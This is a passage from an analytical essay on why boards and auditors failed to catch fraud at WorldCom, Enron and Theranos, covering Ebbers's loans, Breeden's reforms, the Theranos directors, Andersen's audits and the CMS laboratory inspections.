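Ebbers set the board's agenda and ran its meetings, although it had a separate chairman, Bert Roberts. Roberts had been chief executive of MCI and earned more than $1 million a year at WorldCom, but he was usually passive. Nearly all the directors had come from companies that WorldCom bought, and some had become very rich from Ebbers's deals. In September 2000 Ebbers proposed separate "tracker" shares that would follow the results of the company's slower-growing businesses. One director compared the plan to hiding "manure in the closet", and another said later that he had opposed it too, but the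 board approved it unanimously.

The audit committee met for as little as three to five hours a year. Thornburgh thought it had enough financial knowledge but "rarely scratched below the surface". Two of its four members, including the chairman, Max Bobbitt, had started as auditors at Andersen and later became finance chiefs, so a lack of expertise was probably not the committee's main problem. Sullivan appears to have decided whether the head of internal audit spoke at its meetings. WorldCom had one internal auditor for every 3,111 employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at other telecommunications companies.

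More hours would not necessarily have helped the committee, because it could have spent them hearing the same false figures from Sullivan. The time would have been useful mainly for talking to people who worked under him or outside his department.

### Ebbers's loans

The directors did know that Ebbers could not afford a fall in WorldCom's share price. He had borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars from banks, much of it to buy businesses and land, including Canada's largest working cattle ranch, and had pledged his WorldCom shares as security. If the shares fell, the banks could demand more security or repayment. The price dropped from a high of $62 in June 1999 to about $30 in early September 2000, and the banks began making these demands.

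On September 6, 2000, the board's compensation committee agreed to lend Ebbers $50 million and give him a $10 million bonus. It did not set an interest rate, a repayment date or the security he should provide. The full board met the next day and again in October, but did not hear about the loan until November, two days after WorldCom disclosed it publicly. The directors then approved it.

Ebbers used up the $50 million within weeks. The committee refused to lend him more, and he sold three million shares for over $70 million. WorldCom's shares fell after the sale became public, as did those of other telecommunications companies. The committee then resumed lending to him and guaranteed some of his bank debt. By April 2002 he owed WorldCom about $408 million, including interest. The company charged him a lower interest rate than it paid on average for its own borrowing. He used some of the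 money for his yacht-building business and rice farms.

The committee said it made the loans because if Ebbers had to sell his shares, the price would fall and hurt other shareholders. Beresford and colleagues rejected this and called the loans "a 19-month sequence of terrible decisions". In that time the committee discussed Ebbers's finances with the company 26 times. Two members went with him to Bank of America to ask it to accept other security, but the bank refused.

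The directors could tell from this that the chief executive would face ruin if the company reported bad results. That was a good reason to test the results more carefully, even though it didn't show that the accounts were false. At a meeting on line costs for the last quarter of 2000, Ebbers apparently became emotional and warned staff that poor results would ruin him and other directors.

The loans cannot have started the fraud, because the first improper releases came in 1999, more than a year before the loans. But they may have helped prolong it. The loans let Ebbers keep betting on the share price, and employees who knew about them had less reason to think the directors would listen to complaints about him.

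On April 26, 2002, the outside directors met in person without Ebbers for the first time and decided that he must resign. They were angry that he had delayed pledging more of his property as security, and they believed that he had no strategy and had lost Wall Street's confidence. They still promised him $1.5 million a year for life, which the company later canceled. The board was able and willing to remove Ebbers over problems it could see, but it did not yet know about the fraud.

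### Breeden's remedies

Breeden accepted that the outside directors had "little if any chance" of detecting the fraud, given deliberate deception by insiders, weak controls and a poor outside audit. He was much harsher about their deference to Ebbers. WorldCom had met most of the governance standards of its time, and he thought at least 80 percent of its directors would probably have passed independence tests. Yet two of those who passed, Bobbitt and the compensation committee's chairman, Stiles Kellett, had received WorldCom shares worth millions of dollars when Ebbers bought their companies. Breeden concluded that "backbone" and "fortitude" might matter more in a director than anything on a checklist.

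He made 78 recommendations, and WorldCom, which was changing its name to MCI, had to adopt them all unless the court excused it. Every director except the chief executive had to be independent, and none could serve for more than ten years. A chairman from outside management would run the meetings. No executive could receive more than $15 million a year without a shareholder vote. Rules like these would have made it much harder for Ebbers to get his loans.

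Independent directors would have done less to expose the false accounts, because they would have seen the same 42 percent on Sullivan's slides. Breeden also required the directors to meet the finance chief at least once a year without the chief executive. At the old WorldCom, that would have meant another meeting with Sullivan, who was directing the fraud. Breeden's requirement for yearly site visits, separate from board meetings, was more promising, because directors might have met the engineers who were making the real cuts.

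## Theranos: directors who could not judge the technology or outvote the founder

James Mattis, a retired Marine general, joined Theranos's board in July 2013 and toured its headquarters late that year. Breeden had wanted WorldCom's directors to make site visits of this kind, but the tour did little to help Mattis judge the technology. He saw the company's own blood analyzer. According to Lopatto (2021), in *Elizabeth Holmes ‘was in charge’ of Theranos, says Gen. Mattis*, he did not see the commercial machines that two former employees testified ran most of the tests.

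Theranos's directors had two handicaps that the boards of Enron and WorldCom did not have. Hardly any of them could judge a blood test, and Elizabeth Holmes eventually had enough votes to replace them all. These handicaps only partly explain the board's failure, because a director could have learned many of the important facts without laboratory training or a vote.

### The claim and the machines

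Theranos said its own device, the Edison, could run hundreds of tests on a finger prick. Nguyen noted in the appeal ruling that the company developed about 300 tests for small samples while Holmes ran it. The Edison never ran more than twelve kinds of test. Staff tested the other finger-prick samples on commercial machines they had modified, and ran some patients' tests on unmodified ones.

Investors who sued Theranos said it bought some of this equipment through a separate company, Protegic Procurement. Morris (2017), in *Plaintiff*, reported that the investors relied partly on depositions from 22 former employees. Theranos replied that companies developing new technology commonly make such purchases and that it had not meant to deceive anyone. The suit was settled, so no court ruled on the point.

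The reply is reasonable, since a company building an analyzer needs competitors' machines to compare it with. But Theranos also hid the machines from visitors. Former employees testified that they put important guests in a room with a Theranos device that appeared to be testing their blood. The device was running a "null protocol", which tested nothing, while staff ran some of the samples on commercial machines elsewhere. A director who watched such a demonstration and then received an accurate result would have had good reason to be impressed but no evidence that the device worked.

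### How Holmes found her directors

In July 2011 Holmes met George Shultz, a former secretary of state. The meeting was scheduled for ten minutes but lasted two and a half hours, and Shultz joined the board that month. According to *A singular board at Theranos* (Parloff, 2014), nearly all the other outside directors three years later had come to Theranos through Shultz. They included Henry Kissinger, the former defense secretary William Perry, the former senators Sam Nunn and Bill Frist, the retired admiral Gary Roughead, and two former chief executives, Richard Kovacevich of Wells Fargo and Riley Bechtel of the construction company Bechtel.

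Shultz was 93 by then. He told Parloff that Holmes's "purity of motivation" had struck him, and Holmes said they had met at least weekly since 2011. A board assembled through personal introductions has less independent judgment than its size suggests. If Shultz was wrong about Holmes, the people who trusted his introduction were likely to start out wrong too. Each new famous director may also have reassured the next recruit.

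Holmes told Parloff she had wanted "great strategists" who could help change how the country delivers health care. She asked Mattis to advise on leadership and team building, according to CBS News' *Former U.S. Secretary of Defense testifies in court to being duped*. He had no medical background and conceded at the trial that he knew very little about science. These directors were well chosen for dealing with generals and senators. Frist, a heart-transplant surgeon, and William Foege, who joined later and had once led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gave the board some medical knowledge, but their fields were surgery and public health, not laboratory testing.

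Mattis received $150,000 a year and options on 500,000 shares. He also invested about $85,000 of his own money, a large sum for someone who had spent 40 years in government. He had told Holmes he would serve for nothing because he believed in the company, so conviction may have mattered more to him than pay.

### The board that nearly removed her

An earlier, less famous board had come close to dismissing Holmes. *Bad Blood*, the 2018 book by John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who later exposed the fraud, describes the episode. In early 2008 two executives told a director that Holmes was giving the board unrealistic revenue forecasts. The four directors other than Holmes met and agreed to replace her, with one of them serving as temporary chief executive. They called her in to tell her, but changed their minds after she talked for about two hours, admitted to problems with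 her management and promised to be more open. Soon afterward she fired both executives.

The complaint in 2008 was about sales, so the directors did not need to understand blood tests to judge it. They had the power to act, and two insiders had come forward, which John Duncan later wished someone had done at Enron. One of the four directors, Channing Robertson, was a Stanford professor of chemical engineering who had taught Holmes. The directors still accepted a promise from Holmes, whose forecasts had just led them to dismiss her.

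Avie Tevanian, another early director, who had led software development at Apple, was asked to resign after raising concerns, according to ABC News. When an executive fires employees who complain and loses a director who asks questions, fewer people remain who are willing to challenge her, whether or not she intended that.

### One hundred votes a share

In a 2013 letter, Theranos asked its shareholders to approve two classes of common stock. Under the plan, Holmes could exchange her ordinary shares for new ones with 100 votes each (Keown, 2015, *Columnist Reveals Letter That Shows Theranos CEO May Have Tried to Take*). She owned about half of the company's stock, so exchanging all of it would have given her about 99 percent of the votes if every other share carried one vote. Carreyrou puts the figure at 99.7 percent.

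Wayne Guay, an accounting professor at Wharton, told Knowledge at Wharton that he saw Theranos largely as a failure of corporate governance, in which the founder had "complete effective control". She could decide who sat on the board. Carreyrou quotes a deposition in which Shultz said the directors never voted because it was pointless when Holmes would do whatever she decided. Such arrangements, which leave boards with little say over who is chief executive, are common in Silicon Valley, according to *While Theranos’ Board Can Give Advice, Founder Elizabeth Holmes Doesn’t Have To*, California Healthline's summary of a *New York Times* report.

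Holmes had enough votes to win any fight with the directors, but they never started one. There is no sign that they wanted to remove her in 2014 or 2015 and found that they couldn't. Her voting control probably made them less diligent, because people who know they cannot decide anything have less reason to prepare for a meeting or press for an answer.

The directors had some leverage even though they could not outvote Holmes. Delaware law lets directors inspect a company's records for a purpose reasonably related to their role. They could also resign, and Theranos had recruited them partly for their reputations. If two or three former cabinet secretaries had left together because the company refused to answer a question, investors would have noticed.

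### Where the directors got their information

Mattis testified that Holmes was his only source of information about the technology. She also presented most of the material at board meetings. Balwani sometimes gave the financial forecasts and missed some meetings.

Some of the evidence the directors received seemed to come from outside Theranos. Mattis recalled Holmes telling the board in October 2013 that ten of the fifteen largest drug companies had "comprehensively validated" the technology. KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial* quotes him as saying this showed "it wasn't just Elizabeth talking about it". But representatives of several drug companies testified that they had not validated the technology. Holmes admitted that she had put the logos of Pfizer and others on favorable reports about the device, which Theranos then sent to investors and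 Walgreens.

The press coverage had the same defect. One board meeting featured an early *Wall Street Journal* article that described the tests as faster, cheaper and more accurate than conventional ones. Before Parloff interviewed Mattis for a longer article in *Fortune*, Mattis asked Holmes what to say. The article falsely stated that Theranos did not buy analyzers from other companies, which Mattis testified he believed at the time. A director could therefore read Holmes's own claim in a respected magazine and take it as confirmation.

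Theranos also limited what the directors could keep and repeat. Theranos' *Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2015), the slides for a meeting on July 14, 2015, instructed them to return their board papers to headquarters and noted that each binder contained a prepaid FedEx label. Another slide told them not to discuss the device's capabilities in public. The slides scheduled two and a half hours for strategy and half an hour for governance. A full slide explained the duty of loyalty, including the ban on disclosing confidential information, but no slide covered the duty of care. The text of the slides does not mention the accuracy of the tests.

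Theranos had ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, and directors of any company must keep its secrets. But a director who has returned the board papers cannot easily compare this year's claims with last year's, or show the papers to a friend who runs a hospital laboratory.

### What they did after the *Journal* article

In October 2015 Carreyrou reported in the *Journal* that Theranos was running most of its tests on other companies' machines. The directors could have checked this specific allegation. Instead the company's boards issued a statement that they stood "wholeheartedly behind" its management. The statement described the blood tests as faster and less expensive but did not call them more accurate.

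In *For our shareholders*, an email exchange from November 1 that later became a trial exhibit, Mattis (2015) called Holmes's rebuttal "a strong package" and told her he would reread the newspaper articles for any assertion the company had not yet countered with data. He was doing this careful work to help the company reply. With a slightly different purpose it would have been oversight, because a director should want a list of allegations that have no good answer.

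Shultz and Roughead gave depositions in the investors' lawsuit in the spring of 2017. Both said they had believed that Theranos ran all its tests on its own technology, and neither had looked into the allegations. "I didn't probe into it," Shultz testified, according to BioSpace's *Theranos Directors Admit Not Questioning Elizabeth Holmes as Allegations Arose*. "It didn't occur to me." His grandson Tyler had worked at Theranos and warned him about it, so he had heard more than most of his colleagues. Axios reported that as of March 20, 2017, about 17 months after the article, the company had not commissioned an outside investigation.

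At the trial, a prosecutor asked Mattis whether he had known about the other companies' machines. He said that knowing "would have tempered my enthusiasm significantly". He had assumed the Edison would do more than a handful of tests, because otherwise it would be useless to the military.

This testimony should be treated with some care. Mattis told the jury he had earned $50,000 a year, a third of the true figure, and had forgotten that he ever bought stock options. A former director of a fraudulent company also has an obvious interest in saying he was deceived. But his emails from 2015 support his account, because someone who knew the truth would be unlikely to have written them. The depositions are weaker evidence. The parties filed only excerpts with the court before they settled in May 2017, so most of what the witnesses said never became public (Laster, 2018, *Partner Investments, L.P.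 v. Theranos, Inc*). The settlement also ended the investors' claim that several directors had breached their duties.

Meanwhile, the board had become even less suited to an inquiry. Kokalitcheva (2015), in *Theranos restructures board amid questions about its technology*, reported that the company had cut its board from 12 members to five and moved most of the others to an advisory "board of counselors". Two of the five, Holmes and Balwani, were executives whom juries later convicted. A third, David Boies, was a lawyer whose firm represented Theranos. The other two were Bechtel and Mattis. Holmes told shareholders that the change only formalized how Theranos had been run for years, which would mean that most of the famous directors had already been advisers in practice.

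### Kovacevich's question

After the *Journal* article appeared, one director, Kovacevich, emailed Holmes and the rest of the board to check his understanding of the process. He asked whether Theranos tested blood from veins on ordinary laboratory equipment and used the Edison only for tests under review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Kovacevich, a banker, had found the central issue by reading a newspaper. Holmes could have answered yes or no and given the number of tests the Edison ran, but she replied that Theranos was moving from a "traditional laboratory framework" to an "FDA framework". That answer was about regulation and could be read as a yes or a no. Mattis took it to mean that Carreyrou had caught the company "in mid-stride" during a transition. He testified that he continued to think the tests ran on Theranos's equipment.

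Kovacevich made evasion easier by asking Holmes to confirm a fairly innocent explanation that he had supplied himself. He could have asked for a list of every test the company sold, with the machine that had produced each result in the past month. A laboratory needs such records to do its work. Holmes would have had to provide the list, falsify it or refuse, and the directors could have learned something from a refusal too.

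Theranos had included much of this information in another presentation, which also became a trial exhibit. Under the heading "Analyzers we use", it listed commercial machines, including a Siemens Advia 1800. The slides show that the company could describe its equipment plainly, but it is unclear who saw them, so they do not prove that the directors knew.

### Other questions for a layperson

The same presentation introduced one of Theranos's laboratory directors, Sunil Dhawan, as a physician trained in internal medicine and dermatology. Any director could have asked why a dermatologist was running a blood laboratory. There might have been an acceptable answer, because a laboratory director does not have to be a pathologist, but the board would naturally have gone on to ask who did understand the tests and whether it could meet those people.

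Slides for the July 2015 board meeting showed that Theranos planned to serve 50,000 people a day by November, but to have only 6,000 a day on "our new systems" by the end of the year. The gap is a weaker clue than it looks, because "new systems" meant the next generation of devices, and someone could have assumed that existing Edisons would handle the other 44,000. A director could have settled the matter by asking which machines Theranos would use for those people.

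In her letter to shareholders that November, Holmes cited the FDA's clearance as proof that the technology was reliable, but the clearance covered only one test, for a herpes virus. She also cited customers' average rating of 4.84 out of 5, although customers can judge only the service, not the accuracy of their results.

Directors could easily have learned something by visiting a Walgreens store as ordinary customers, calling Pfizer or asking for the bank balance. Theranos had built its reputation on the finger prick, but staff took much of the blood from veins, which was partly why Walgreens cut back its plans for new locations. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that the company had $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week, enough for less than two months at that rate. The directors had no audited accounts to check the forecasts against, and it is not clear which financial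 figures they received.

Mattis was particularly well placed to catch Holmes's false claim to investors that the military was using Theranos devices in Afghanistan. He had commanded American forces in the region until the spring of 2013, and he testified that to his knowledge the military had never deployed the device there or anywhere else. He would have recognized the claim as false, but there is no evidence that he ever saw it. Like Enron's directors, who did not read LJM2's offering memorandum, Theranos's directors would have benefited from reading what the company told investors.

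### The same blood on two machines

Mattis proposed the best check on the Theranos device before he became a director. In October 2011, while still in command, he wrote to Holmes that he was looking for a way to try the device in a quick pilot project. He later proposed comparing it side by side with the devices already in use on large Navy ships, to find out whether it was faster or more accurate, according to Ordonez (2021), in *Former Theranos board member, investor testifies against Elizabeth Holmes*.

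Such a test is simple to arrange. Someone outside the company draws blood from volunteers, divides each sample, labels the parts with codes, and sends one part to the new device and two to an established laboratory. The laboratory's two results show how much ordinary results vary. If they differ by 2 percent on average, while the new device differs from both by 15 percent, a director who knows no chemistry can see that the company needs to explain the discrepancy.

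Smaller differences, like those in Mark Pandori's comparisons, are harder to interpret. Blood from a finger can also differ slightly from blood from a vein. An outside pathologist could have dealt with both problems by deciding, before anyone saw the results, how large a difference was acceptable for each test. The directors would have needed expert help for perhaps a few days.

The location of the test also matters. In its own laboratory, Theranos could have passed by running the samples on a commercial machine, much as it did for important guests. On a ship, the device would have had to produce the results by itself, so the military trial would have tested the technology and also shown which machine was running the samples.

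The trial never happened. A regulatory expert at the Defense Department contacted the FDA about Theranos, and in 2012 Mattis was still pressing to deploy the device, according to Fortune (2016). The next year he joined the board and invested his savings, although nobody had yet compared the machines. He later told the jury that being impressed by Holmes was no substitute for "having the device prove itself", the George Herald (2021) reported. He had set that standard for a possible military purchase but did not insist on it when he became a director.

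In November 2015 Holmes proposed her own comparison to the directors. Visitors to Theranos would take a finger-prick test and also give blood from a vein, which the company would send to several laboratories to show how much the results varied. This would have been a poor test of the Edison, because Theranos would have controlled the samples and any disagreement among the other laboratories would have made its own errors look normal. Holmes also proposed a much better idea, studies run by independent laboratory staff, but Mattis testified that the credible outside tests he was waiting for never came.

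### Whether expert directors do better

After the scandal, many people criticized Theranos for having too few medical experts on its board. But appointing directors who understand the business may not be enough. Enron and WorldCom both had accounting fraud despite having accounting experts on their audit committees, Jaedicke and Wakeham at Enron and two former auditors at WorldCom.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act encourages public companies to appoint such people by requiring each company to disclose whether its audit committee has at least one "financial expert" and, if it has none, to explain why. The Securities and Exchange Commission first proposed a definition centered on accounting experience, then widened it to include people who had supervised accountants, such as chief executives. Jaedicke would very probably have qualified under either version, so the rule would have changed little at Enron.

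Statistical studies are more encouraging than these cases. *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2005), by Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha, matched each of 159 American public companies that had restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with one of similar size in the same industry that had not. Independent boards and independent audit committees made no measurable difference. But companies were less likely to restate their earnings if the board or audit committee had an independent director with financial expertise, and more likely to if the chief executive belonged to the founding family.

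The design cannot show that the experts prevented restatements, because well-run companies may find it easier to recruit them. Restatements are also an imperfect sign of fraud. Many only correct honest mistakes, and a sharp director can increase their number by forcing a company to correct its accounts.

An older study by Mark Beasley (1996) reached a different result on independence. It compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 that had not, and found that the companies without fraud had a larger share of outside directors on their boards. Having an audit committee made no significant difference. The two results may be compatible. Most large companies had plenty of outside directors by 2000, so adding one more may have mattered less than in the 1980s.

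Jeffrey Cohen and colleagues (2014) found that audit committees monitored the accounts better when their accounting experts also had experience in the company's industry. Patrick Badolato, Dain Donelson and Matthew Ege (2014) reported that financial expertise was associated with less earnings manipulation when the committee's members also had high status relative to the company's managers. Experts may be of little use if managers can ignore them. Theranos had the opposite problem, because few boards have ever had more status but its directors had little relevant expertise.

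Access to information may matter more than either. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied companies that new rules had forced to add outside directors. This partly avoids the problem of comparing companies that chose their own boards. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where information was hard to get. The study measured performance, not fraud, and covered only public companies. But a secretive private company whose directors mail back their papers would be an extreme case of information being hard to get.

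Directors with expertise also might not use it to restrain managers. Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have understood those risks, and shareholders may have wanted them.

None of these studies is about scientific expertise, but Theranos itself offers some evidence on it. Robertson, the chemical engineer, was on the board that let Holmes stay in 2008. Frist and Foege were on the board of counselors when it joined the statement of support in 2015. All three had some relevant training, but probably none of them ever examined the Edison's results as a laboratory director would.

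Pfizer's experts questioned Theranos closely when the two companies worked together in 2008. A Pfizer representative testified that the answers to technical questions had seemed oblique, deflective or evasive, and Pfizer had no meaningful business with Theranos after that year. Pfizer's staff could recognize a poor answer, and they did not need Holmes's permission to stop working with her company. A laboratory scientist on the Theranos board could have asked the same questions, but by 2014 Holmes could have replaced that scientist with someone who would not ask them.

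## Why the auditors did not stop it

By 2014 Holmes could replace any director who became difficult. An external auditor should be harder to silence than a director, because the firm has other clients and can refuse to sign the accounts. Arthur Andersen audited both Enron and WorldCom and signed their accounts every year, even though its partners saw much of the danger at Enron. At WorldCom they missed entries that an employee later found within minutes. Theranos appears to have had no completed audit in the years when it raised most of its money.

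### Enron: Andersen saw the danger

Andersen put Enron in its highest risk category, "maximum". In May 1999, before Enron's board had voted on LJM, a fund that Fastow would manage, David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, asked Andersen's technical specialists about it. One of them, Benjamin Neuhausen, emailed back that the idea was "terrible from a business point of view" and asked why any director in his or her right mind would approve it. Duncan replied that he couldn't agree more.

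Duncan still told Fastow that Andersen would accept such a fund, provided that Enron's chief executive and board approved it. He had a reasonable case for leaving the decision to them, since an auditor does not run the client and a conflict of interest is not in itself an accounting error. But there is no sign that he told the directors what he thought of the idea. Their approval reassured Andersen, even though they were themselves taking comfort from Andersen's review of the deals.

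Duncan's team also overruled Andersen's own accounting specialists, which the firm allowed partners in charge of a client to do. One dispute was over whether Enron could count one Raptor's spare assets toward another's shortfall. Carl Bass, another of the specialists, objected to parts of the Rhythms and Raptor deals, but some of the team's memos recorded him as agreeing with treatments he had opposed. In March 2001, Andersen took Bass off Enron matters after Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, complained about him. The directors relied on Andersen's approval and could not have known how contested it was.

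On February 5, 2001, fourteen Andersen partners met, some by telephone, to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They considered nearly the same questions that Enron's directors had failed to ask. According to an email one of them wrote the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he was earning from LJM and how much of Enron's income came from its deals with LJM. Someone asked whether Enron sought competing bids, and Duncan said he did not believe so.

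Andersen's partners kept Enron as a client, reasoning that they had the right people and processes to manage the risk. They also agreed to suggest that Enron's board set up a special committee to review whether the LJM deals were fair. There is no evidence that Duncan passed on the suggestion when he met the audit committee a week later. A special committee might have started asking about Fastow's earnings eight months before the newspapers did.

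Andersen's partners discussed the fees from Enron, which had paid the firm $52 million for 2000, including $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. They thought the total might reach $100 million a year. They decided that the amount was not a problem as long as the types of services were acceptable.

One of those services was internal audit, which Enron had handed to Andersen in 1994. If an internal auditor misses a weakness in a company's controls, a separate external auditor may catch it. A firm that does both jobs has to criticize its own work. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed the directors for allowing this and urged a ban on it. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed limits on such work in 2000, Lay, with Duncan's help, wrote to its chairman to defend Enron's arrangement.

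Andersen's partners may have believed that Enron's accounting was aggressive but within the rules, which is roughly what Duncan told the directors, so this evidence does not prove that Andersen gave its approval in exchange for fees. The removal of Bass is stronger evidence against Andersen than the size of the fees, because it shows that a manager at Enron influenced who checked his accounting.

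### WorldCom: Andersen did not look

Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen knew WorldCom was capitalizing line costs. But they saw only part of Andersen's files, and its staff refused to speak to them, so they had to infer the auditors' reasoning mainly from the firm's working papers.

An auditor can check a sample of the entries in the accounts, or check the controls that should keep false entries out. For example, if the auditor confirms that a company requires two signatures on every payment, it can examine fewer payments. At WorldCom, Andersen relied heavily on checking controls, which made sense for a company with millions of transactions. But staff at headquarters added the false entries outside the ordinary system after each quarter had ended, so good controls over ordinary payments would not have stopped them. Andersen had told the audit committee about its approach,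 but the members apparently did not understand it.

WorldCom's auditors knew it was a risky client. Their software rated its risk "high", and they raised the rating to "maximum". "If this job is not maximum, none are," one partner wrote in 1999. They also rated managers only "fair" at giving them unrestricted access to information and people. Yet they judged the risk of fraud to be moderate at most. Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that the "maximum" rating led to extra testing or that anyone told the audit committee about it.

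In June 2001 the audit team met to brainstorm how WorldCom's managers might falsify the accounts. The team named capitalizing costs improperly and adding entries from headquarters, which WorldCom had already combined to falsify its accounts for the first quarter of that year. The auditors decided that both were unlikely and that their existing tests would cover them.

Those tests started from the forms authorizing each capital project, so they could not have caught the false assets, which had no such forms. To catch them, Andersen would have had to start from the total and check what made it up. Its files contained two figures for the value of projects finished in the first nine months of 2001, $2.7 billion and $5.6 billion. Capitalized line costs for those months came to about $1.8 billion, so they may explain only part of the gap. The investigators found no sign that anyone at Andersen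 had asked about the gap.

Managers also knew what the auditors planned to examine. In August 2001 Andersen sent WorldCom the procedures it would use to audit capital spending, and Troy Normand, a manager, wrote to the controller, David Myers, "You know what my only concern is." Within days, staff moved $544 million of capitalized line costs out of the accounts that Andersen was about to audit. They moved another $560 million in September, and Andersen did its work in October and November. The transfers may have a more innocent explanation, since an accountant had complained that WorldCom was not writing these assets down over time, as it must once they are in use. The investigators could not interview the people involved.

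The simplest way to find the false entries was to search the general ledger, WorldCom's main accounting record. Andersen repeatedly asked for access to the computerized version, and managers refused. Myers wrote in April 1999 that "we fought" Andersen over this for two years. Meanwhile, Ebbers, Sullivan and Myers signed quarterly letters stating that the auditors had received all the financial records. Andersen accepted the refusal and relied on what managers told it about entries from headquarters. It missed one entry of $334 million and another of exactly $560 million, neither of which had any identifiable support.

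Andersen also used software that looked for unusual changes from one period to the next. The partner in charge of the audit told Congress that the software had found nothing requiring more work. But the purpose of the fraud was to remove unusual changes, so the software was less likely to find anything when the fraud worked well. The auditors also sometimes ran the software incorrectly, comparing two different sets of WorldCom accounts.

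WorldCom altered some of the documents it did give Andersen. One regular report listed revenue that headquarters had added without assigning it to a sales region. This revenue came to $299 million for the third quarter of 2001, and Stephanie Scott, who ran financial reporting, feared the figure would attract attention. The version Andersen received showed $88 million, because staff had spread the rest across the regions and over three months. Scott later said the changes corrected mistakes, but her colleagues called the document the "Special" report in emails, and WorldCom kept using the original figures internally.

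This deception partly excuses Andersen, but in October 2000 Steven Brabbs, a WorldCom finance manager in Britain, told Andersen's British team that headquarters had ordered a $33.6 million reduction in reported line costs that his staff could not support. The British auditors told their American colleagues, who asked senior managers about it and noted that WorldCom "forgot to tell us". Myers reprimanded Brabbs. The investigators found no evidence that Andersen asked for documents supporting the reduction, although similar entries in the United States were many times larger.

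Andersen did not know about the fraud at WorldCom, but it knew that managers were refusing to show it the ledger. It could have refused to sign the accounts or complained to the audit committee, and it apparently did neither. A complaint might well have worked, since the directors did not need accounting expertise to understand that the company was withholding records from its auditor. When the audit committee did hear about the capitalized costs in June 2002, it acted quickly.

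### Theranos: the audit that nobody required

Investors in Theranos had less protection, even though the company hired accountants. Its controller, So Han Spivey, gave outside firms information for auditing, tax and stock valuation, according to CBS News' *Theranos Trial*. But she testified that the company went years without audited accounts and said she thought this was unusual, according to the publication *CFO*.

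According to a second-hand summary of her testimony quoted in stupid.blog's *Theranos, Part 2-2*, the accounting firm KPMG planned to audit 2009 and 2010 together, but disagreed with Theranos about certain items and never issued an opinion on either year. There is no sign that another firm finished an audit before the large fundraising rounds of 2013 and 2014. Dan Mosley, a lawyer, asked Holmes for audited accounts in 2014, never got them and invested $6 million anyway, according to The Irish Times' *Theranos trial exposes investors’ carelessness in dealing with Holmes*.

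If the account of KPMG is right, an audit firm did withhold its approval at Theranos, but this made no difference. The SEC requires public companies to have audits, while a private company needs one only if its investors, lenders or directors insist. Francine McKenna, a journalist who covers auditors, pointed out that most of Theranos's prominent investors controlled or ran public companies that had to pay for their own audits (McKenna 2019).

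Some Theranos investors were afraid to insist on an audit because they risked losing their place in the deal to someone who did not demand one. Lisa Peterson, who handled the DeVos family's $100 million investment, testified that her firm might not have been invited back if it had done too much checking. Christopher Lucas's firm put in about $7 million without seeing financial information, after Holmes said that a leak could help competitors crush the company.

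An audit would have exposed some of the lies. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023) states that Holmes told one investment firm Theranos had earned over $200 million from the military and drug companies. It had actually earned about $290,000 from military-linked bodies and $9.6 million from drug companies. Her lawyers argued that part of the difference between her figures and the accounts was revenue not yet recorded from signed contracts. That may explain some low revenue figures, but it does not explain a claim about money Theranos had already earned.

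Auditors do not vouch for forecasts, which Theranos exaggerated even more. Holmes gave Spivey a 2015 revenue estimate of $100 million for her work with an outside firm on pricing employees' stock options, while investors received a forecast of $990 million. Nguyen noted that Theranos reported total income of under $2 million to the tax authorities that year. A director who asked for both forecasts would have had a strong reason to investigate. Directors also had no finance chief to ask, because Holmes had dismissed Henry Mosley from that job and never replaced him, according to CFO Dive.

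### What the laboratory inspectors found

An audit could not have established whether the Edison gave correct results. That was the job of the laboratory's director and of inspectors working for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates blood laboratories.

Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, resigned in November 2014 because he felt pressured to vouch for results he did not trust. Federal law required a qualified laboratory director, so Theranos could not leave the post empty, as it had the finance chief's. It appointed Balwani's dermatologist, Sunil Dhawan, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours in total that year. CMS later held Dhawan responsible for all the laboratory's failings.

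Inspectors first visited Theranos during the Walgreens launch. In December 2013 they cited several problems, Fortune (2016) reported, but did not expose the company. They had the expertise to judge the Edison but did not see it because, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Holmes had deceived them by sending them along a route that passed only other companies' machines.

CMS inspectors who came unannounced in September 2015 found that Theranos's laboratory had kept reporting patients' results after its equipment failed quality checks. Their 121-page report described failings in five areas. The failing in hematology led to a finding of "immediate jeopardy", which the agency uses for situations likely to cause serious injury, harm or death, according to KQED. Only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories had deficiencies in hematology, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*.

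Dark Daily (2016) reported that the most serious finding involved tests of how quickly blood clots, which Theranos ran on ordinary machines rather than the Edison. The inspectors discovered a badly run laboratory without having to settle whether Holmes's invention worked. They gave the company ten days to respond, and in March 2016 they rejected its proposed corrections as not credible.

The finding did force Theranos to examine the Edison. A new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, told Holmes that the device was reporting a prostate protein in women's samples at levels that should appear only in men. She offered explanations that prosecutors called implausible. Das concluded that the machines had never worked and voided two years of their results, as The Almanac (2021) reported. Rosendorff had raised similar concerns without success. The main difference was that Das had the backing of an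 agency that could shut the laboratory.

### Fees, lawsuits and reputation

Coffee argued that gatekeepers such as auditors gave in to managers during the 1990s because the legal risk of doing so fell and the rewards rose. In 1991 the Supreme Court shortened the time investors had to sue for securities fraud, and in 1994 it stopped them from suing people who had only helped someone else commit it. In 1995 Congress made securities fraud suits harder to start and generally limited less culpable defendants to their own share of the damages. Over the same period, the large accounting firms came to earn much more from consulting.

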